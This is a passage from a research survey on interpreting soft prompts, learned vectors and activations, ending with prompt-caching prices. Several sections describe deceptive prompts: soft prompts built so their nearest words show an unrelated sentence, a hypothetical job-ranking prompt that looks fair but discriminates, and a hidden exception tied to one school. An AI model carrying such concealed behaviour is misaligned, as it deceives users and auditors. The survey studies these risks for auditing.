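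Here ℓ is the loss on the task's test examples, and $P^*$ is the soft prompt of the same length that unrestricted training finds. In other words, $\tilde{P}$ does the task almost as well as $P^*$, but its nearest words spell out *t*.

To find such soft prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a distance term to the usual training loss:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lVert P_i - E_{t_i}\big\rVert^2$$

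The new term pulls each vector towards the embedding of the corresponding token of *t*. With γ = 0, the method is ordinary prompt tuning. A larger γ brings the vectors closer to the text but lowers accuracy, and the researchers found 0.01 to be a reasonable compromise.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile. Each search and each comparison run without the distance term started from the embeddings of the target text and ran for 2,000 steps. The researchers then projected the trained vectors to words by dot product and measured how many words matched the target. The table gives averages over all 62 texts, and the last column comes from a separate test with true descriptions of each task.

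| Task | Accuracy without distance term | Accuracy with unrelated text | Relative loss | Word overlap | Relative loss with true description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two grades) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| AGNews (topics of news articles) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8% | 97.4% | 1.4% |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
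| TREC (kinds of question) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3% | 86.1% | 0.5% |

On four of the five tasks, the soft prompts matched at least 94% of the words and lost no more than 2% of their accuracy. On the fifth, TREC, they matched fewer words and lost more accuracy.

One target text for SST-5 was a 19-word sentence about whether people with other interests in life are "passive sheep". A soft prompt whose nearest words matched the whole sentence graded 51.2% of the reviews correctly, about as many as an unrestricted one. Another matched 18 of the 19 words (94.7%), with "terrible" in place of "passive", and graded 53.6% correctly. A third, whose nearest words exactly matched a line of computer code that keeps a number within limits, scored 50.5%. One of its near-copies had the word "terrible" in the middle of the code. The grades in SST-5 run from "terrible" to "great", so the word that didn't fit was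 the only clue to the task. This resembles the surviving answer words in T5.

If a soft prompt's nearest words were closely related to its function, vectors near a true description of the task should work better than vectors near an unrelated text. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five true descriptions for each task and repeated the experiment. The average relative loss was 1.6% near the true descriptions and 1.4% near the unrelated texts. Average accuracy was also nearly the same, at 81.1% and 80.7% respectively. With only five descriptions per task, the differences between individual tasks probably mean little.

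The method works better with longer target texts. Word overlap stayed below 60% with target texts of four tokens but was close to 100% with 14 or more, with little loss of accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy. On SST-2, the relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights.

Ordinary training doesn't produce such misleading sentences; the researchers had to build them in. But someone else could do the same to deceive users. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. Customers who checked only its nearest words would see a description of a fair ranking, but the vectors would make the model discriminate against a minority.

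### Why the nearest words are a poor guide

One cause is that infinitely many vectors share each nearest word. Khashabi and colleagues prove this for any true distance, such as Euclidean distance. Let *r* be half the distance from the embedding $E_w$ to the closest embedding of another word. If *P* lies within *r* of $E_w$, then for every other word *u*

$$\lVert P - E_u\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert E_w - E_u\rVert - \lVert P - E_w\rVert \;>\; 2r - r \;=\; r \;>\; \lVert P - E_w\rVert .$$

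So *w* is the nearest word for every point in a ball of radius *r* around its embedding. The experiments used the dot product, which is not a true distance, but a simpler argument gives a similar result. Multiplying a vector by any positive number multiplies all its dot products by that number, so the same word still has the largest one. Any word that is nearest to one vector is therefore nearest to infinitely many, though some words may not be nearest to any. The proof holds for models of every size, but it doesn't show that each region contains vectors that perform well on a given task. The evidence for that is the experiment with 62 texts on GPT-2.

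Ordinary prompt tuning has no term in its loss that moves the vectors towards relevant words. Adding a term for readability may not solve the problem. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a search for vectors that both perform well and have readable nearest words can find vectors whose nearest words form a fluent sentence about something other than the task. They designed their own loss to find such vectors.

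Many different vectors also work about equally well, so the nearest words may depend on where training started. The experiment with 62 texts is good evidence for this, and crammed vectors for the same text are often far apart. The reason is less certain. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that input vectors have great influence because they pass through every layer, which would explain why larger models showed more waywardness. But the larger GPT-2 models are wider as well as deeper, and the researchers compared sizes only on SST-2. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts can be very effective even in untrained networks, so vectors can steer a network in which no token has acquired a meaning.

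Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language, and they warn against interpreting them as text. Patel and colleagues suggest this may matter because a model's original training uses only the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour in the space between them may be irregular. The low cosines in Gemma fit this explanation, and the same study found that vectors trained to fill a gap in a phrase such as "Be ___" produce internal activations more like those of text. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the wayward soft prompts in GPT-2 lie close to real words and their nearest words are still misleading.

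### Searching for readable prompts

Patel and colleagues set two requirements for a readable soft prompt. The nearest words must be faithful, meaning they have the same effect as the vectors, and they must make sense to a person. The soft prompts that Khashabi and colleagues built meet only the second.

A method can guarantee faithfulness by making the final prompt consist of real tokens. Wen, Jain and colleagues, in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, do this with a method called PEZ, which projects the soft prompt at every training step:

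$$P' = E_{\mathrm{proj}(P)}, \qquad P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(P')}{\partial P'}$$

PEZ measures the loss with the nearest words, $P'$, but applies the correction to the soft prompt $P$. Some earlier methods moved the prompt back to the nearest words after each step, so a step too small to reach a new word had no effect. In PEZ, small steps add up until a vector is closer to a different word. At the end, PEZ keeps only the words.

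On SST-2 with GPT-2 Large, the PEZ prompts scored 88.1%, compared with 80.8% for the template alone and 93.4% for a soft prompt. They achieved about 58% of the soft prompt's improvement over the template. Unlike a soft prompt, they also worked in other models. On OPT-6.7B, a Meta model about nine times as large, they averaged 71.7%, compared with 58.7% for the template alone, though results varied widely from prompt to prompt.

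A prompt made of real tokens isn't necessarily readable. Wen and colleagues also searched for prompts that describe a given picture, and they call the results "a mix of real words and gibberish". The prompt for one picture contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the picture's two main elements, but also "prevmaverick" and "ecuador". Another, for a picture of a surfer inside a wave, contained "surfing", "assaulted" and "regrann". Removing "assaulted" did not spoil the image, but without "regrann" the image generator sometimes added a second person or drew a broken surfboard.

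Patel and colleagues tried to make such prompts more readable by also rewarding low perplexity, meaning wording to which another language model assigns high probability. PEZ failed in their BoolQ test, where its best score of 38% was the same as with no prompt, so they turned to RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes text prompts. They used it to produce SST-2 prompts for DistilGPT2, a reduced version of the smallest GPT-2.

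| What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Example of a five-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and a little low perplexity | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Low perplexity only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |

The table shows that this search did not find a readable prompt that performs well, which is a weaker claim than Patel and colleagues' conclusion that there is a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. Adding the reward for low perplexity reduced accuracy by ten points without making the prompt any easier to understand. Repetition is an easy way to lower perplexity, and with 15 tokens the search produced "Site Site Site Manager Manager Manager" and so on. The last row is little evidence for a trade-off, since a search that ignores accuracy should be expected to end up at the level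 of guessing. The experiment also had no ordinary written instruction for comparison, so it cannot show that a readable prompt has to perform worse.

The same method did somewhat better at rewriting Yelp reviews in a different style. Rewarding low perplexity lowered the score for preserving content by about 10%, but it made individual words more recognisable, with "description" replacing fragments such as "Ggrated". The words still did not form a coherent instruction.

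### Text prompts that people can't read either

Text prompts made by optimization consist of real tokens, so their obscurity can't be due to vectors that lie between words. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) started from an ordinary instruction, collected 100 answers to it from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, and searched for another text prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. This approximately minimizes the KL divergence from the original instruction. The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a sample of them and keeps the best one.

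For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7 from the original. GPT-4, asked to guess the instruction from the answers, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. Over 100 instructions, the optimized prompts came closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses in 92% of cases when the search started from such a guess, and in 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

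GPT-4 never received the original instruction, so its guesses are not the best readable alternatives. For the soil question, it missed the request for exactly two ways, whereas the optimized prompt at least contains a piece of the word "ways". A paraphrase by someone who knew the instruction would probably have come closer. The result shows that an unreadable prompt can imitate an instruction well, but leaves open whether a readable one can too.

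Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the optimized prompts more readable. Penalizing improbable wording made the prompts somewhat more fluent, but they were the closer match in only 30% of comparisons with unpenalized prompts. Restricting the vocabulary to tokens from English text removed the strange characters without significantly changing the match, but the prompts still did not read as sentences.

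These unreadable prompts also often worked in other models. For prompts found using Vicuna, GPT-4 gave its top rating to 75% of the answers from Google's Gemini Pro, 62% of its own answers and 36% of those from Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts must therefore contain something that different models respond to in similar ways, perhaps recognisable pieces such as "aerate soil".

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, searched for ten-token prompts that made a model write a particular sentence, then studied 208 successful ones for Pythia-6.9B to see which tokens mattered. The researchers could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. These tokens are probably there because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions. The last token mattered most. It usually led naturally into the sentence that followed, and replacing it almost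 always ruined the result.

The researchers then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. Some tokens were fillers, meaning the model needed a token in that position but hundreds of unrelated ones would work. Others were keywords with only a few possible substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". This helps explain a result that had puzzled Melamed and colleagues, who found that replacing a token with a marker for an unknown word harmed optimized prompts more than ordinary ones. Their test tried only one replacement, so it could not distinguish fillers from keywords.

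People can partly recognise which tokens matter. The tokens that the four researchers marked as important had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. However, the researchers knew the subject well and could see the model's output as they worked, so an outsider with only the prompt would probably do worse.

These experiments are further evidence that the training objective is a major cause of unreadable prompts. A search that optimizes only for the model's output tends to find unreadable prompts even when every position must hold a real token.

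### Which results researchers have repeated on newer models

Much of the evidence about nearest words comes from old or small models. Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion weights, and Wen and colleagues ran their main text experiments on GPT-2 Large. Patel and colleagues' study of the trade-off is recent, but it used DistilGPT2, which is even smaller. A prompt search on a model that can barely follow instructions may reveal little about models trained to follow them.

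Researchers have tested unreadable text prompts on a wider range of models. Melamed and colleagues repeated their search on Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, with similar results. Rakotonirina and colleagues confirmed their main findings on five more models, including Pythia-12B and the instruction-trained OLMo-7B-Instruct.

The test on Gemma 3 4B confirms that a soft prompt's nearest words can still be meaningless in a recent model trained to follow instructions, even when the vectors imitate a simple instruction almost perfectly. It did not test whether the vectors can be made to match an arbitrary text. Two studies of newer methods treat it as settled that they can. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, call projection onto the vocabulary problematic for this reason, and Kongsomjit and colleagues, who work with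 Llama-3.1-8B, cite the GPT-2 experiments. The proof that many vectors share a nearest word applies to these models too, but it does not show how much accuracy a soft prompt for Llama would lose by matching an unrelated sentence. The trend across GPT-2 sizes, measured on one task, suggests that it would lose very little.

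## Attempts to have a model describe learned vectors in words

A learned vector has its effect only through the model's layers, but nearest-word projection doesn't run the model. Researchers have therefore also tried running the vector through the model and having the model describe it in words.

The simplest way to get a description is to put the soft prompt in the input and ask the model what it means, but this often fails. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for models that find objects in pictures. When asked about its soft prompt, the model usually named the token used to initialize the vectors, which was a blank space. When the question came with a picture, the model listed objects instead of explaining the prompt. A soft prompt acts as an instruction, so the model tends to carry it out even when asked to describe it.

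### Moving activations into a describing prompt

Ramati and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called InSPEcT, which runs the model twice. In the first run, the model processes only the soft prompt, and a program records the activations of its *n* vectors at some layer $\ell$. In the second run, the model receives a list of short task descriptions, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by *n* placeholder tokens. At a layer $\ell^*$, the program overwrites the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones:

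$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell^*} \leftarrow \mathbf{p}_i^{\ell}, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, n$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of the *i*-th soft-prompt vector and $\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell^*}$ is the activation of the *i*-th placeholder. The model then continues the text. The natural continuation of a list of task descriptions is another description, and only the copied activations carry information about which task to describe.

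Ramati and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the five classification tasks from the waywardness experiments. For each task, they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies during training. They measured what share of the task's labels each description contained and how many words it shared with reference descriptions. The best descriptions contained every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 for word overlap. One for film reviews read "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Others were just lists, such as "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" The researchers left the fifth task, TREC, out of these results; both its soft prompts and their descriptions were poor.

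Descriptions generally improved as training made the soft prompts more accurate, and longer soft prompts had clearer descriptions. But Kongsomjit and colleagues, using a different method, got good descriptions of soft prompts that produced correct answers less than half the time. They suggest that these soft prompts may contain the right instruction, which an 8-billion-parameter model then fails to carry out.

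InSPEcT depends heavily on the choice of the two layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried all 1,024 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and found that most produced nonsense. The search took about 25 minutes per task on a large GPU. The pair that worked best on a sample of their artificial classification tasks recovered none of the labels when they used it on new tasks of the same kind. The search also needs a known description of each task, which someone trying to read an unknown soft prompt doesn't have.

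### Shortcuts and missing labels

Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for flaws in soft prompts. In SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, some words occur mostly with one label. For example, "outside" is more common when the second sentence follows from the first. A model can exploit such words without understanding the sentences. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and changed the second text to a question about which features distinguish the labels. Words with known biases appeared more often in the replies than with untrained vectors, while common words and randomly chosen words appeared slightly less often.

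They then checked the replies against the model's behaviour. If 65% of the examples containing "outside" have a certain correct answer and the model gives that answer for 70% of them, its bias is 5 points. The bias was generally positive when the replies mentioned biased words and centred on zero when they did not. A sign test gave a *p*-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which probably overstates the certainty because many of the cases were saved copies of the same ten soft prompts. The result is still good evidence that the replies reflect what the vectors do, since the researchers measured the bias separately from the replies.

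On SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts may not capture the full range of grades. However, with these soft prompts the model graded 43.1% of the "terrible" reviews as "terrible" and 50.1% as "bad", so the vectors did make the model use a label missing from their description.

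### A model trained to translate soft prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model specifically to translate soft prompts into written instructions. The model, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA matrices, receives the 20 vectors of a soft prompt and learns to write the instruction for the task those vectors were trained on. They trained it on 539 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with ten paraphrases of each instruction to reduce overfitting, and tested it on another 96.

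They also built a simpler translator that only lists a classification task's labels, and trained it on artificial tasks with five related labels each. On new tasks it found 80% of the labels. For a soft prompt that distinguishes five musical instruments, it listed all five but wrongly added "harp", "cello" and "banjo".

To test the general translator, Kongsomjit and colleagues gave its descriptions to Llama as prompts. They generated ten descriptions per task, kept the one that worked best on the training examples and tested it on new inputs. The descriptions averaged 0.22 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.70 for the soft prompts, so they retained about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's descriptions retained 13%.

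The 32% makes the translator look worse than it is, because the real instructions don't score much higher. On the training tasks, they averaged 0.236, and a paraphrase of each averaged 0.269. The translator learned to write instructions of this kind, so even a perfect translation would score far below 0.70. Its descriptions score 80% to 90% as high as the real instructions. This comparison is rough, because the scores come from different tasks and choosing the best of ten descriptions raised the translator's average from about 0.18. But on the test tasks, a quarter of the descriptions did at least as well as the real instruction.

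Most of the gap therefore comes from information the instructions leave out, such as the output format. The translator had no examples of how to express this information. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator learns to describe what a task is, but not how the soft prompt gets the model to solve it.

The translator also invented details, which the average does not show. For a task of judging whether one sentence could be the result of another, it correctly gave the answers as "plausible" and "not plausible", but described the task as being about plot holes. It described a soft prompt for separating facts from opinions as a classifier of Amazon food reviews. For SST-5, it gave the labels as "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO", which have nothing to do with film reviews. The translator's wrong descriptions are as fluent as its correct ones, whereas InSPEcT's output is often visibly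 garbled when it fails.

### New words that a model can define

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and train only its embedding. The new word is in effect a one-vector soft prompt that can be used within a sentence. Every training question ends with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and is paired with an answer that shows what the word should mean. For example, the answers for one word are all a single sentence long, and the answers for another are all wrong. Training makes these answers more probable and the model's usual answers less probable.

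Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to define the words, although the training data contained no definitions. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They also asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, turn the replies into one description.

A model's definition could be made up, so Hewitt and colleagues devised a test called plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with its description and score the model's answers, for example by word count or a rating of how flattering they are. The score is calculated like the share of a system prompt's effect, with 0% meaning no change from the model's usual answers and 100% meaning as much change as in the training answers. The table also gives the result for the first synonym Gemma offered.

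| Intended behaviour | New word | Description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, except for the frequent use of "like". Gemma's definition may have contributed little even to that result. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the description on how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies.

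The 127% for wrong answers shows that a description can pass the test on one score and still be wrong about what the word does. That description tells the model to be "completely unhelpful and brief", or to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such replies score well on a measure of wrongness, but giving them is different from giving a normal-looking answer that is false.

### Synonyms that work only on models

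One of the synonyms Gemma gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". Hewitt and colleagues thought this made little sense, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

Each new word started from the embedding of either "accurate" or "single", and some of the other odd synonyms may simply be synonyms of that starting word. For the short-answer word, which started from "accurate", Gemma offered "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word trained on frequent use of "like", which started from "single", it offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Similarly, the model for pictures named the blank space from which its vectors had started. This explanation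 doesn't fit "lack". Asking for "accurate" answers also closed 27% of the gap to short answers, so a synonym can pass the plug-in test because the ordinary word happens to have the right effect, and not because it captures what the vector learned.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained three new words together, one each for answers that are short, contain many numbers, or are more probable according to a stronger Gemini model. The last would be hard to describe in an ordinary instruction. When they requested all three at once, 67% of Gemma's answers met the probability requirement, compared with 24% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But only 47% contained enough numbers, compared with 87% with the examples. The new words scored higher overall, 0.48 against 0.39, but the examples did slightly better for short answers with numbers.

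### Vectors trained inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tested whether placing vectors in a sentence makes them easier to describe. It started with an ordinary soft prompt for "Be concise."; the words nearest to its vectors were meaningless. When asked about this soft prompt, Gemma 3 4B answered "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way", which mixes the instruction with the question. Other descriptions, such as "Rewrite.", were wrong. With a soft prompt for answering in Spanish, every description was in Spanish, because the vectors affected the description as they would any other answer.

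The study then trained the vectors inside short phrases, which varied from step to step: "Be ___", "Act ___", "Please ___", "You should ___" and the blank with no phrase around it. The phrase usually supplied the command, so the vectors only had to supply its content. They imitated "Be concise." about equally well, removing 99% of the KL divergence compared with 97% before. Gemma now described them as "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise." For the Spanish vectors, it wrote "Please respond in Spanish." in English.

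The study also compared the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. In the middle of the model, the written instruction "Be concise." activated 532 features. The ordinary soft prompt activated 5 of these, mostly ones that respond to anomalies and noise. The vectors trained inside phrases activated 36, including features for conciseness and brevity. For the Spanish instruction, the overlap rose from 10 to 27 of 210 features.

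The vectors imitated "Be concise." almost perfectly while activating less than 7% of the instruction's features at that layer. The study does not determine whether the model produced the same behaviour in a largely different way or whether most of the 532 features have little to do with being concise.

A third target had no original instruction. The study changed the model's activations directly, which made it write dark literary prose, and trained vectors to imitate the result. Here the phrases reduced the share of divergence removed from 76% to 66%. The descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which suits the style, but also "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", apparently an invented name.

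This is too little evidence for a general rule. The study covers three targets on one small model, and both written instructions were only a few words long, so they were probably among the easiest to describe. The study also did not test whether the descriptions had the same effect when used as prompts. The method works only if the people who train the vectors choose to use it, so it can't make somebody else's soft prompt readable.

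### Recovering an instruction from strings of numbers

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, got clear descriptions of 128-vector soft prompts without putting a phrase around the vectors. They put the vectors where the system prompt normally goes and asked the model to repeat its system prompt.

They wanted to detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt to instruct Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They aimed to recover the instruction from 10,000 of these lists.

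In principle the data identify the instruction. Let $s^*$ be the original instruction, *x* a list of numbers and *y* its continuation. The expected loss of any other instruction *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\Big].$$

*H* is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the continuations are, and it doesn't depend on *s*. The second term is never negative and is zero when *s* is the original instruction, so no other instruction can have a lower expected loss. This result assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, and in practice nobody can try every possible text.

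Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first trains a soft prompt on the data and then has the model describe it one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it generates many candidates and places each one in the system prompt together with the sentences already chosen. It keeps the candidates that best help the model predict the training data, which filters out many bad descriptions. Without this filtering, the model often wrote "You are a helpful assistant" or repeated the question.

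The table shows results for four animals, with five runs each. LARGO is an earlier method that also describes a soft prompt. GCG (the method behind the "evil twin" prompts) and GBDA search directly for a text prompt.

| Prompt | Loss on new number lists | Answers naming the animal as favourite | Prompts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | – |
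| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 80% | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |

The prompts from GBDA predicted the number lists almost as well as those from LARGO, but they were gibberish and hardly changed the model's favourite animal. A text can therefore fit the data well without capturing the part of the instruction that affects the model's behaviour on other tasks. SALVE's descriptions did change the model's answers to questions about animals, even though the search never used those questions.

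The method also worked on preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. Hu and colleagues selected examples that would make a model sycophantic or malicious. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that revealed the trait. With randomly selected data, the prompts were nearly always generic. But the recovered prompts contained invented details. For example, one combined a promise of only compliments with a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs".

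### Decoded text that answers the question

*Say More with Less* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Gist-COCO, which turns compressed prompts back into text so that other models can use them. An encoder compresses an instruction or a retrieved passage into about ten vectors for the language model FLAN-T5, whose decoder then writes them out as a short text.

This text often answers the user's question or repeats the input instead of giving a description. The encoder can work out the answer in advance because it also receives the user's input. When the passage was about the film *Page 3* and the question asked who directed it, the decoded text was "Madhur Bhandarkar". Such texts can still be useful. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-7B scored 22.8 with no passage, 34.9 with the decoded text and 43.3 with the full passages. The decoded text kept 59% of the passages' benefit and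 was about 99% shorter.

Text can pass a plug-in test by giving the answer to the question instead of describing an instruction. Checking that the same text works on many different inputs would catch most of these cases.

### Tools that translate activations into text

Researchers have also built general tools for putting a model's activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer questions about another model's activations. The training includes questions about system prompts, but these prompts are ordinary text, not learned vectors.

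Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes an activation *h* in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description *z* alone. Training reduces the difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\,\big]$$

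Here $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The descriptions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what an activation means, so it avoids a limit of the soft-prompt translator, which can learn only from tasks with written instructions. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

These descriptions contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the rebuilding model is a weak check on any single claim.

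The tests for false details used ordinary text, so the tool may not work as well on learned vectors. Soft prompts can produce very unusual activations. With the ordinary soft prompt for "Be concise.", the sparse autoencoder's error in the middle of the model was roughly 50 times its error on random tokens. The tool might describe such activations badly, and readers couldn't tell this from the fluency of the description.

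### Checking a description

A description should depend on the vectors and not just on the describing model's other input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some common tests, a describing model could answer from the original input text without access to the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, instead of reporting how the model that produced the activation interpreted it.

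One control is to repeat the procedure without the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* did this for object detection. Its model described the objects in pictures while the soft prompt was active, and a summary of these descriptions became a text prompt. Detection was 4.1 points better on aerial pictures and 2.6 points better on documents than with a text prompt produced the same way without the soft prompt. On categories that the model already described well, the soft prompt made no difference or made results worse. Without the control, a good text prompt for those categories would have looked like a successful translation of the vectors.

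The result also depends on which effects the check measures. Plug-in evaluation usually measures one score, while KL divergence compares all of the model's output probabilities when it is given the description with those when it is given the vectors. The KL test can be much harsher, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' instruction to check each result. But it also includes differences in phrasing, so a poor result doesn't prove that the description is missing something important.

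An accurate description can also be incomplete. Hu and colleagues warn that a single recovered prompt may show only the most noticeable effects of a dataset. Ramati and colleagues found the shortcuts in the SNLI soft prompts when they asked specifically about features, so what a description includes depends partly on the question. The describing model can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles that have them for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) advises checking a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

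Omissions of rare behaviour are the hardest to find. Suppose a soft prompt makes a model rank job applicants fairly unless an application mentions a certain school. If none of the test applications mentioned the school, the description "Rank these applicants by their qualifications" would pass a plug-in test and have a low KL divergence, since the vectors and the description would lead to nearly the same output. The experiments on soft prompts and new words did not include hidden exceptions like this, or vectors trained to make the model describe them falsely.

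## What deployed systems use, and what reviewers can check

The large commercial services take instructions as text, so most of their customers never have to interpret a learned vector. According to documentation from late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cache long instructions to make them cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic also replace the older parts of long conversations with something shorter. Customers can read Anthropic's replacement but not OpenAI's.

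### Caching the text

When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the keys and values it has already computed. OpenAI stores these numbers instead of the tokens, and reuses them only if everything up to the end of the cached part matches exactly, so a changing timestamp near the top prevents reuse. Like gist tokens, the cached numbers are unreadable to people. But they are the same numbers the model computes from the full text, so caching loses nothing, and the text remains a complete record of the instruction.

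The table gives current terms from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and Google Cloud. Prices are for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, as multiples of each model's ordinary input price. Google's minimum length is the one it lists for Gemini 3 models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Price when storing the text | 1.25 or 2.5 | 1.25 or 2 | 1 (1.25 from January 12, 2027) |
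| Price when reusing it | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Lifetime | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours | 5 minutes, renewed by each use, or 1 hour | At most 24 hours |

The higher storage prices are for longer cache lifetimes. The Google column describes automatic caching, but Google Cloud also lets developers create caches themselves and keep them as long as they like for an hourly storage fee. For one Gemini Flash model, that fee is $0.50 per million tokens until the end of 2026, so storing a 100,000-token handbook costs five cents an hour.

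These discounts have weakened the financial case for compression. When OpenAI introduced caching for GPT-4o, the discount was 50%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API*, and on its newest models it is 95%. OpenAI now suggests that some developers make their prompts longer, to reach the minimum length for caching. Let *M* be that minimum, *w* and *r* the prices for storing and reusing text, and *N* the number of requests. Lengthening a prompt to *M* tokens saves money if its original length is more than

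$$L^{*} = M\left(r + \frac{w - r}{N}\right).$$

With ten requests and the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, *L\** is about 174 tokens. Shortening a prompt can therefore raise its cost. Sending a 1,100-token instruction ten times with caching costs as much as 1,870 ordinary tokens, because the developer pays 1.25 times the normal price for the first request and 0.05 times the normal price for each of the other nine. If the developer cuts the instruction to 400 tokens and the whole prompt is then too short to cache, the instruction costs as much as 4,000 ordinary tokens over ten requests.

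The price of an instruction also depends on its position. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI places the text from a request's separate "instructions" field after the conversation and charges full price for it every time. To get the discount, developers have to put reusable instructions at the start of the input.

### Replacing old text with a summary

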